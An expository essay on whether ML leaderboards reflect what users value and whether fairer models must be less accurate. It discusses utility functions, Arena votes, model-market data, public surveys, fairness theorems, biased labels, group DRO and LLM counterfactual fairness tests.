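Software agents now run this kind of experiment without much human help. In the usual loop, which researchers call AutoResearch, a language model edits another model's training code, trains that model for a fixed time, keeps the edit if a chosen score improves, and then tries another. This follows the leaderboard habit more strictly than human researchers do, since the agent doesn't consult colleagues or investigate side effects, and usually has only one score to go on.

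Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictGuide*, tested what happens when the agent can see more. Let S be the error on the task, so that lower is better. The gain from an edit is

G = S(before) − S(after)

An ordinary loop decides mainly on G. Two edits with the same G look identical to it, even if one of them relieved some tension within the model and the other made it worse. ConflictGuide first identifies two desirable behaviors that pull against each other in the model at hand and builds measurements of them. The agent works with the task score alone for a while, typically for 100 edits. After that it also sees how each edit changed the competing behaviors. The rule for keeping an edit changes as well:

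keep the edit if G > τ, or if G lies in a set range between 0 and τ and A > a

Here τ is the threshold between a substantial gain and a marginal one, A measures how much the edit reduced the conflict, and a is the smallest reduction that counts.

In matched comparisons, the share of proposed edits that improved both behaviors rose from 7.2% to 13.1% once the agent could see measurements of them, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. More surprisingly, the task score benefited too. Searches that used the task score alone tended to stall, while those with the extra measurements kept improving and ended with a task error up to 28% lower. In the one model where Xu and colleagues tried showing the measurements from the start instead of later, the agent settled on one type of remedy and explored less.

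In one set of runs, on an image classifier that must also recognize unfamiliar images, most of the improvement came from showing the agent more metrics. The error measure was 1.18 when the agent saw only the task score, 0.89 when it saw several metrics, and 0.85 with the full method. Describing the trade-off in the prompt without giving measurements of it did not help, as the error was then 1.20.

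The gains were uneven, and on a model of fluid flow, two of the three searches virtually tied with the ordinary loop. The tests covered fluid dynamics, image classification, image compression, graphs and time series, but not language. The competing behaviors were technical, such as a network's ability to remember past inputs against its ability to process them in complex ways. Worst-group accuracy and the faithfulness of explanations may behave differently. ConflictGuide also still puts the task score first, rejecting any edit that makes it worse, however much the edit helps the other behaviors.

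## Do the users of a model want what leaderboards reward?

A leaderboard is a good guide for people outside research only if they would pick the top model themselves. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky use basic economics to explain why these users often wouldn't pick it.

Economists use the word utility for the benefit a consumer gets from a good, expressed as a number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compare two utility functions. One belongs to a practitioner, meaning anyone who puts NLP models to use. The other belongs to the leaderboard, which they treat as if it were a consumer too. They admit that this is unorthodox, but it lets them compare like with like. In symbols, their two functions are roughly

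U(leaderboard) = g(rank)

U(practitioner) = f(accuracy, speed, size, energy use, robustness, fairness, …)

They assume only that a better rank never lowers g and that improving any one quality never lowers f if the others stay the same. Practitioners can weigh the qualities however they like.

If a team raises a model's accuracy from 88% to 89%, everyone who uses the model benefits a little, but the leaderboard's reward, g, doesn't change unless the model overtakes a rival. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a simple model that counts short word sequences scores 78%, a modest neural network scores 81%, and a large model built on BERT scores 92%. Plenty of people might be happy with a lightweight model at 85%, but the leaderboard gives researchers no reason to build one. This argument works only if nearly all the credit goes to first place or if other large models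 already score between 85% and 92%, because otherwise the new model would come second out of four. On the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the submitted models were indeed large and more than 85% accurate.

Leaderboards also don't account for the computing power a model needs to make predictions. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, had the best scores on several tasks when most researchers lacked the computers to run it, so it was of no use to them whatever its rank. Robustness and fairness don't improve a model's rank either, unless the test data happen to measure them. There were exceptions even in 2020, such as StereoSet, a leaderboard that ranked language models by how unbiased they were.

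The worry about cheap models now looks weaker. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky already knew of some models built to save money, including DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than BERT, 60% faster and nearly as good. Many more have since become available. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 651 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to language models, and found that the cheapest tenth cost 50 to 150 times less than the most expensive tenth.

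There is less reason to expect the market to do the same for fairness, because customers notice a high bill but pay nothing extra when a filter removes harmless posts.

### Three websites and three filters

Even users who care only about accuracy can want different models. In the invented example of the toxicity filters, let p be the share of a site's posts that are in the dialect. Then

accuracy of X = 0.95(1 − p) + 0.75p = 0.95 − 0.20p

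accuracy of Y = 0.91(1 − p) + 0.89p = 0.91 − 0.02p

X is more accurate than Y when 0.04 > 0.18p, that is, when the dialect's share of posts, p, is below about 22%. On a site where 10% of posts are in the dialect, X gets 93.0% right and Y gets 90.8%. On a site where the share is 40%, X gets 87.0% and Y gets 90.2%. The owners of the two sites have the same goal, but a leaderboard whose test set has 20% dialect posts will rank X first, which is the better choice only for the first site.

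The owner of another site must give the author a reason whenever she removes a post. She chooses Z because a moderator can point to the words that triggered the removal. Z's accuracy is 0.88 − 0.04p, which is lower than Y's for every value of p, so Z can never rank first on overall accuracy. She may still be right to choose it, even though Z makes 38 fewer correct decisions per thousand than X if 20% of her posts are in the dialect.

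Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to publish costs and worst-group scores so that users can decide how much weight to give each measure.

### Asking people and observing their choices

Most users couldn't write down the weights they give to a model's different qualities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking them how much they would pay per 1,000 requests for a classifier that answers in 200 milliseconds, and how much more they would pay if it answered in 100. The extra amount estimates how much utility the added speed provides. Alternatively, researchers can record which models people use and look for a utility function that would make those choices the best ones. Economists call this revealed preference, as opposed to the stated preferences that people report in a survey.

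If a survey asks whether fairness is important, most people will say yes, because they give up nothing by saying so. Asking how much they would pay for different improvements forces them to compare, but the money is hypothetical, and a rich company will offer more than a small charity for an improvement that both need equally. People also cannot say what they would pay to fix a flaw they have never noticed.

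Observing real choices avoids some of these problems, but different motives can produce the same choice. If one site buys X and another buys Y, an observer might conclude that the second owner cares more about fairness, when the two owners only have different readers.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) describes developers favoring a model that cost more and scored lower than a rival. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Yet Claude remained the most popular model in both coding apps that Fradkin examined. It may have been better at coding in ways the benchmark missed. Developers may also have trusted the brand, or used tools that worked better with Claude. Google also limited use of the new Gemini at first, so some developers may not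 have had a free choice. The usage data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Votes on anonymous answers

Brand matters less if people don't know which model they are choosing. Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, call a tie or reject both. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 128,000 of these votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate utility functions. A language model scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the team recorded features of style such as length, tables and links. Simplified, a voter's utility from an answer is

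V = value of its style + value of the model's other traits − w × L(s)

where s is the accuracy score, L(s) is the utility an answer loses by scoring s instead of 10, and w is the weight this voter gives to accuracy, which averages 1. If the voter doesn't reject both answers, the probability of choosing A over B is

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

An answer that scored 10 for accuracy won 57% of the time against an otherwise identical answer that scored 7, which in turn won 73% of the time against one that scored 3. Accuracy had a larger effect than anything else, but most of its value lay in avoiding bad answers. An answer that was one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, so the extra length helped more than raising accuracy from 7 to 10.

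Voters also differed a great deal. By these estimates, 16% of them gave accuracy no weight, while a quarter gave it at least 1.6 times the average weight. The average voter slightly preferred answers with a table, but 42% preferred answers without one.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with this spread of tastes and offered them ten models. For 53% of the users, the best model differed from the one that was best for the average user. When a program picked the answer that best suited each user and request, its choice beat the answer from the average user's best model in 65% of comparisons. The models it picked had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for the average user's best model. People can therefore be better off with lower-ranked models, even when price is ignored.

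The 16% figure is less certain. A voter who fails to spot an error looks the same in the data as one who doesn't mind it, and the model that scored the answers also makes mistakes. Because the team treated each vote separately, some of the variation may come from one person wanting different things on different days. We can also learn very little about fairness from votes like these, because each visitor sees only the answers to their own request and can't know how well the model serves anyone else.

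### How organizations choose a language model

Organizations pay for their models, so they have a stronger reason to choose carefully. Demirer and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. No model led in every kind of work. Programmers used models that scored close to the best on benchmarks, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. Most usage overall went to models well below the top, so for many purposes buyers did not think the highest-scoring models were worth the extra money.

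But buyers often chose models that cost more than others with similar scores. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark results, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. According to *State of AI* (2026), a report on usage of the same marketplace, businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices for quality and reliability, because a few dollars matter little if the model saves a developer an hour, while hobbyists are much more sensitive to cost. This explanation is plausible but would be hard to test, because neither price nor benchmark score measures reliability.

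It is also unclear how many firms compare models. In any given month, more than half of the firms in the data used only one, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were experimenting rather than assigning different tasks to different models. A firm that has tried only one model has revealed little about its preferences. The data also come from an unusual group of customers. Programming makes up nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, and Azure offers only a limited set of models.

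*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) advises teams choosing models for their own applications to test each model inside the application, with the settings they will use, and to treat cost as one of their goals. That includes the cost of testing, which can be substantial when a language model does the grading. A cheap model may be useless because the provider won't supply enough capacity.

Researchers do not always choose this carefully themselves. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) draws on interviews with eight computer scientists, three of whom worked in NLP. It reports that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. The claim that all eight used them seems overstated, because five had previously known little or nothing about leaderboards and only three described using one to narrow down their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues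 and other people they trusted.

Seven participants wanted leaderboards to add cost figures, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. Every participant preferred rankings based on human votes to rankings based on fixed tests. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their work with the best available models, while nobody in the other fields reported this pressure. An NLP researcher may therefore need the top-ranked model to get a paper accepted but prefer a cheaper one for everything else.

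These views come from eight people, six of them students and all recruited through one Canadian university and its contacts, so we can't tell how common they are. But the request for cost figures closely matches what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommended six years earlier.

### Accuracy and explanations in the eyes of the public

The public rarely chooses the models used in hospitals or courts, so researchers have to ask people what they would want. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They first asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions, even if the AI performed accurately. Representative samples averaged 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. Participants considered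 explanations more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

The researchers then asked people to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, although other participants had rated explanations most important under those same conditions.

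These answers are consistent. People want both accuracy and an explanation more when a decision matters more, but rating the importance of each doesn't show how much of one they would give up for the other. The slider comes closer to measuring that trade-off, but it is crude, since nobody would deploy an AI that was not at all accurate, however well people understood it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. In their largest study, with 1,344 people, stakes and scarcity had extremely small effects on the choice.

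People may answer differently when they have time to think. In 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues organized two citizens' juries in England, which they describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The 18 members of the public on each jury spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the question, then voted on which of three imaginary systems to use in four situations.

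| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In these votes, the jurors cared about what somebody could do with the explanation. High stakes alone can't account for the votes, since a criminal case can be as serious for the defendant as a transplant is for a patient. An explanation seemed much less useful to someone receiving a kidney. As one juror put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But someone who is turned down can use an explanation to try to improve their chances, and explanations can also help people find and correct bias.

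However, the jurors had to trust the accuracy figures. Lipton's pneumonia model would probably have done well in such a vote because its predictions matched the hospital data. Only someone who could see how it treated asthma would have known that it was dangerous. People who prefer accuracy to an explanation may still need the explanation to know whether to trust the accuracy score.

### What practitioners and the public value

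In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) found that the American public picked performance as a priority more often than AI practitioners did, and fairness less often. They asked Americans to pick the five most important of twelve values for AI systems, and analyzed answers from 516 people in a representative sample and 140 practitioners. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners also picked safety less often than the public did, and inclusiveness and dignity more often.

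The survey also asked what developers should do when two values conflict. Most people put privacy ahead of performance. They were most divided over fairness and performance, with the public split almost equally and practitioners leaning more towards fairness. Across all groups, people favored performance in a medical clinic and a film streaming service, but fairness in banking and marketing.

Politics explains part of the gap between the groups. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance, and 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this difference in political leaning accounts for about 27% of the difference in how practitioners valued fairness. They found most of their practitioners through Twitter, so the sample may not represent the profession. The survey defined a fair system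 as one that works equally well for everyone and doesn't reinforce stereotypes, which combines two qualities that Cabello and colleagues found to be unrelated.

On performance, leaderboards may be closer to what the public wants than to what the people who compete on them say they value. But they leave out privacy, which most of the public would put first when goals conflict, and they measure safety only in part, if at all.

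In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave questions from the same survey to a range of language models and looked most closely at the eight with the most consistent answers. The five values these models picked most often were also the practitioners' top five: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. They did not include performance, the public's second choice. The models' rank correlation with the practitioners ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 (where 1 means the same order), compared with 0.37 to 0.53 for the public. A development team that asked these models what users want, instead of surveying users, would mostly get answers that reflect practitioners' views.

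The models' answers also changed when Yamani and colleagues asked them to rank specific software requirements, each reflecting one of the values. The models had tended to favor fairness and privacy over performance when asked about the values directly, but performance came first or second when they ranked requirements in the medical, marketing and streaming examples. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may answer differently. The comparison also relies on human answers from 2022.

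### The people a model judges

"The user" usually means the person who chooses the model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write about practitioners, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and visitors to Arena vote on answers to their own requests. Someone whose post is removed by a filter, or whose loan application is rejected by a bank's model, has made no choice from which to infer their preferences.

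Suppose that 5% of the posts on a site are in the dialect. The owner compares 94.0% accuracy for X with 90.9% for Y and buys X. For a person who writes only in the dialect, p is 1, so she compares 75% with 89%. She and others who write as she does would choose Y, but the owner chooses the filter. Publishing worst-group scores would help only if the owner cared about them. Even then, the choice would depend on the owner's concern for these writers rather than on their own interest in being heard.

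The law can give a buyer a reason to want explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan, as van der Veer and colleagues note. A lender under this rule is in the same position as the site owner who chose Z, and needs a system that can supply reasons whether or not the lender values them.

Companies can also ask the people their systems judge what they want. The citizens' juries tried to do this, but most jurors were imagining a situation they had never been in. Guessing what affected people want is a poor substitute for asking them. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, for example, people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

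## Must a fairer model be less accurate?

The usual argument for a trade-off is one line long. Let H be all the models a team could train, and let F be the ones among them that pass some test of fairness. Every model in F is also in H, so

lowest error in F ≥ lowest error in H

Ruling out unfair models leaves fewer to choose from, and the most accurate of those left can at most match the most accurate model overall. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) quotes an earlier paper that drew a strong conclusion from this: "demanding fairness of models always come at a cost of reduced accuracy".

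The inequality is true, but it doesn't show that a fairer model is always less accurate. The two sides can be equal, since the most accurate model may already be fair. The argument also compares the best model of each kind, and training rarely finds either. A team that uses filter Z from the invented example (87.2% accurate, with a gap of 4 points between standard English and the dialect) can improve both accuracy and fairness by switching to filter Y (90.6%, with a gap of 2 points). Finally, the inequality is guaranteed only when both sides use the same data and the same measure of error. A fairness rule that raises the error on the training texts may lower it on new ones, because it can stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

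How much accuracy a fairer model loses also depends on the definition of fairness. A perfect filter satisfies equalized odds but, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out, can violate demographic parity, which here requires equal removal rates. Only demographic parity would therefore make the filter less accurate. If 10% of the 800 posts in standard English and 5% of the 200 posts in the dialect are toxic, the way to equalize removal rates with the fewest errors is to remove ten harmless dialect posts as well. Accuracy falls from 100% to 99%, and all the wrongly removed posts are in the dialect.

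### Conflicts between definitions of fairness

Two well-known theorems, one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and the other by Chouldechova (2017), are about conflicts between definitions of fairness, though people sometimes cite them as proof that fairness reduces accuracy. Both apply when a model makes mistakes and the groups have different base rates. For a toxicity filter, the base rate is the share of a group's posts that really are toxic.

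Chouldechova's result follows from simple counting. Take N posts from a group with base rate p. The filter misses some share of the toxic ones, the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) posts. If its precision is v, then for every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of harmless posts, N(1 − p), gives the false positive rate (FPR):

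FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

If a filter has the same precision and false negative rate in two groups but the base rate p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Here is the calculation for base rates of 10% and 30%, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic posts | 100 | 300 |
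| Toxic posts flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless posts in total | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A harmless post in the second group is almost four times as likely to be removed. The site can equalize this risk only by letting either precision or the share of toxic posts caught differ between the groups. If it keeps precision at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 2.2% in both groups, the filter will catch only 21% of the second group's toxic posts. If itKeeps the same false positive rate but catches 80% of those posts, precision in the second group rises to 94%, and a flag becomes stronger evidence against a writer there than in the first group. The dispute over COMPAS, the American risk tool, took the same form, with critics comparing false positive rates and the tool's makers comparing precision.

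The formula does not include accuracy. In the last case, the filter with equal error rates would be more accurate than the one in the table, if it were possible to build.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration, which means that a given score implies the same probability in every group. They also proved that the closer such a score comes to the best possible with the information the model receives, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. Even the best possible score usually leaves some errors. A team that trains only for accuracy has therefore in effect chosen one definition of fairness, and may have to give up some accuracy if it wants another.

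### Biased labels

So far, we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that 10% of the posts in each group are toxic, but that annotators who don't know the dialect also marked 20 of the 180 harmless dialect posts as toxic. A filter that reproduces every label scores 100%, but it removes 20% of dialect posts and 10% of the others. A filter that judges every post correctly removes 10% of each group, but it scores 98% because it disagrees with the 20 wrong labels.

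The fairer filter is the only one that makes no mistakes, but anyone who compares removal rates with test scores will conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by two points. Worst-group accuracy is even more misleading here, because the fairer filter matches the test labels on only 90% of dialect posts and so looks less fair as well as less accurate.

Wick and colleagues created this situation deliberately, since researchers rarely have unbiased labels for real data. In some tests they generated all the data artificially. In others they treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS data as the truth and produced a second set of labels biased by group. They defined fairness as demographic parity, trained classifiers on the biased labels with and without a fairness rule, and scored every classifier against both sets of labels. The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores against the biased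 labels, but they scored higher than the ordinary classifier against the true labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias.

Wick and colleagues openly assume that the true labels have nothing to do with group membership. If so, a classifier that approves one group more often than another must have the wrong rate for at least one of them. They anticipate the objection that this argument is circular, and reply that a classifier that guesses at random also treats groups equally, so fairness alone can't guarantee accuracy. The reply is reasonable, but the result still depends mostly on the assumption. When they ran a version of the COMPAS test in which the assumption was false, the fairness rule lowered accuracy at first and helped only once the labels were bad enough.

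They also tested selection bias, which arises when the way people collect training data creates a link between group and label that doesn't exist elsewhere. The ordinary classifier learned the false link and was unfair to the protected group. Two classifiers that enforced fairness on the training data overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. A third did well. It used a large set of unlabeled examples that didn't have the same bias, and added a penalty to the training loss:

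total loss = loss on labeled data + η × (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

The averages come from the unlabeled examples, and η sets the strength of the penalty. One of the two methods that overcorrected in this experiment was reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others. *How to be fair?* (2024) disputes part of the experiment, arguing that selection bias should have produced different results. It finds that reweighing corrects for selection bias but not for biased labels.

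According to the NeurIPS summary of the reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers found both the technical contribution and the experiments lacking but accepted the paper for its ideas. One reviewer wrote that it had changed how they thought about fairness.

Later work has supported the main idea without simulated labels. *ABCFair* (2024) tested a range of fairness methods on a dataset about school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each student. Among models trained on the biased labels, fairer ones were less accurate when scored against those labels but more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a team that compares methods on biased labels, as is usual, could pick the wrong one. This result comes from one dataset, and few others have both kinds of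 label.

### Choosing whom to help

Biased labels can't explain every case in which a fairer model loses little accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used the recorded outcomes as they were. They studied four programs that could help only a limited number of people or places. Three came from projects with government agencies. For the fourth, they used public data from a crowdfunding site, without the site's involvement, so that others could repeat the work.

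| Problem | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| School dropout in San Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of leaving | Students too old for their grade and others |
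| Classroom crowdfunding in the United States | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer schools and others |

Accuracy in these tasks meant precision, the share of those selected who had the predicted problem. Fairness meant equal recall, so that someone in need had the same chance of selection in either group. Without correction, recall was 50% higher for white people in the mental health task, and the disparity among students reached 250%.

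To correct the model, the researchers ranked the people in each group by the model's score and chose a separate cutoff for each group, so that recall was equal and the total number selected stayed the same. They set the cutoffs on data from one period and tested them on the next, as an agency would have to. Recall became much more equal, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. In a first experiment on the mental health data, which covered every model they had trained, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. A more complicated method, which chose the best model for each group separately, did no better and was less reliable for small groups.

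The likely reason is that help was scarce. A program that can reach only 500 people selects those ranked highest, and many people just below the cutoff also need help. Suppose the program drops the last 40 people it would have picked from one group and adds the next 40 from the other. If 22 of those dropped and 21 of those added need help, the program reaches one fewer person in need, and its precision falls by 0.2 percentage points.

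Rodolfa and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. It also suggests that fairness should reduce accuracy more when a program has more places, because the program has to go further down the ranking, where it may need larger adjustments to make recall equal. The loss should also be greater when a model has much less useful information about one group than another. This is a concern for language, because a dialect may be rare in the training texts. Their correction also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. A county may have that in its records, but a website would have to guess its writers' dialect from their posts.

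### Dialect and training for the worst-off group

Sap and colleagues, whose experiment showed that annotators judged tweets differently once they knew the likely dialect, also found that classifiers trained on the existing data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" as other tweets. Because that data contains the annotators' bias, testing against the same labels will overstate how much accuracy a model loses by treating the dialect fairly. Relabeling the data would remove some of the bias, but an algorithm that minimizes the average error would still give little weight to a dialect that is rare in training.

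Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, is a way to change that. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2019. Where ordinary training minimizes the average loss, group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimize over models f: max over groups g of L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it measures each group's loss, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total loss. It needs group labels only during training, so a website could use the trained model without guessing anyone's dialect.

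Large neural networks can memorize every training example. Every group's loss is then near zero, so weighting the groups makes no difference, though the model may still fail on new texts from the smaller groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked only when combined with strong limits on how closely the model could fit its training data. With these limits, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

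On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that mention different identities, Koh and colleagues found that group DRO improved accuracy in the worst group but lowered it slightly overall. Models trained the ordinary way classified about 92% of all comments correctly and 56% in the worst group, compared with about 90% and 70% for models trained with group DRO. Most people who care about the worst-served group would accept losing two points overall to gain fourteen in that group.

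Part of that loss in accuracy arises because the benchmark puts toxic and harmless comments in separate groups. If a borderline comment has a 30% chance of being toxic, a model trained for average accuracy should not flag it. A model trained for worst-group accuracy may have to flag some such comments to avoid missing too many toxic ones. This trade-off applies even to the best possible model, whatever it has learned about the identities involved.

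Group DRO tries to raise the lowest group score. *What is Fair?* (Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian, 2019) points out that methods that only try to equalize scores can do harm. When groups differ in size, requiring equal performance can make results worse by different amounts in different groups.

### Fairness can change when accuracy doesn't

Experiments on small language models show no fixed rate of trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (Bui and von der Wense, 2024) compares two ways of preparing a language model for a task. In full fine-tuning, researchers adjust all of the model's numerical settings. With adapter modules, they leave those settings unchanged and train new ones amounting to less than 1% of the total, which in this study made each pass through the data about 30% faster. The tests covered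 four models and three datasets, two on toxic text and one on guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

Adapters mostly reduced accuracy by less than one point, and never by more than about 1.5. They changed fairness more, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, a type of adapter, for two of the models on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. The gaps measure violations of equalized odds between posts that mention an identity and posts that don't, so lower is better.

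| Model | Balanced accuracy | Gap for religion | Gap for race | Gap for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, full | 79.7 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA | 79.4 | 22.6 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, full | 80.4 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, LoRA | 79.7 | 21.5 | 12.4 | 2.5 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on toxic posts and the accuracy on harmless ones.)

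LoRA made both models less fair on religion and fairer on race. Some of this is chance, as the same gap typically varied by one to three points between training runs. Across the datasets, though, adapters changed little when the fully trained model had small gaps, but could make large gaps much larger or much smaller. A team that switched to adapters after checking only accuracy would not know how the gaps had changed.

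An accurate model is not necessarily fair, but a team can sometimes find a fairer model with little or no loss of accuracy by training several and comparing them.

### Debiasing and language models

Researchers have also tried to make language models fairer by removing stereotypes from them. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) surveyed techniques for doing this in the language models of the time and found that better scores on tests of stereotyping often came with worse text prediction. The better scores are hard to interpret, because the tests check whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to others, and a model that has become worse at predicting text may rate both about equally. Cabello and colleagues found no correlation between this kind of bias and unequal performance across groups, so a team could make its model worse at predicting text without serving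 any group better.

Newer models can do many tasks on request, and users can try to make them fairer through instructions. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models from 2024 and 2025 on grading customer service staff's calls, a job that companies increasingly give them. The models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed a detail that shouldn't affect the answers, such as the agent's name, and asked again. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed.

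Average flip rates ran from 5.4% to 13.0%. Models with similar accuracy differed a good deal.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (low effort) | 81.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 10.6% |

These results show no sign of a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. GPT-5 mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o and more consistent, but it beat the other two on both. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate and was right 93% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B had the highest flip rate and was right 66% of the time.

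That makes sense for this kind of fairness, because the correct answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't depend on the agent's name. If a model's answer flips when the name changes, one of the two answers is wrong, so its error rate across both versions must be at least half its flip rate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a model can be wrong both times.

Flip rates can overstate the effect of changing a prompt, however, because models sometimes change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku never did this, but DeepSeek-R1 did 9.0% of the time, so most of its flip rate of about 10.9% may be noise. The largest effects also had little to do with identity. Adding notes from earlier coaching sessions flipped 16.4% of answers on average, compared with 6.8% for changing the agent's gender. Changing the agent's name to suggest another ethnicity flipped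 6.0%, or 9.7% when the agent also used phrases associated with that ethnicity. Claude 4 Sonnet decided which altered transcripts still had the same meaning and could stay in the test. This may have favored its own results, although human reviewers agreed with at least 98% of those decisions.

Telling the models to be fair helped a little. The flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points in seven of the eight models given such instructions, and rose by 0.3 points in the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

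### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that unequal performance is a built-in feature of learning, and supports this with three theorems. They use the ratio between two groups' errors instead of the difference. Let m be the lowest error that any rule could achieve on group b, let p be that group's share of all cases, and let r be the error on everyone else divided by the error on group b. When r is 1, the groups do equally well. The first theorem assumes that m is above zero, meaning that some cases in group b are impossible to get right consistently. Then

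overall error ≥ r × m if r is at most 1

overall error ≥ (1 − p) × r × m if r is greater than 1

Suppose that 20% of posts are in a dialect, that no filter can get below a 5% error rate on them because some are truly ambiguous, and that a filter can classify standard English posts perfectly. The best filter then makes errors on 1% of all posts. The only way to equalize the two groups' error rates at this point is to raise the rate for standard English to 5%. That raises the overall rate to 5%, adding 40 mistakes per 1,000 posts, all in standard English, without any benefit to the dialect's speakers.

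Than overstates the theorem in writing that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair". If the lowest possible error is 5% in both groups, the most accurate filter also has equal error rates, and the inequality holds without any loss of accuracy or fairness. Accuracy and fairness conflict only if the groups differ in how hard they are to classify correctly. Than mentions this condition when discussing the theorem, but not in its formal statement.

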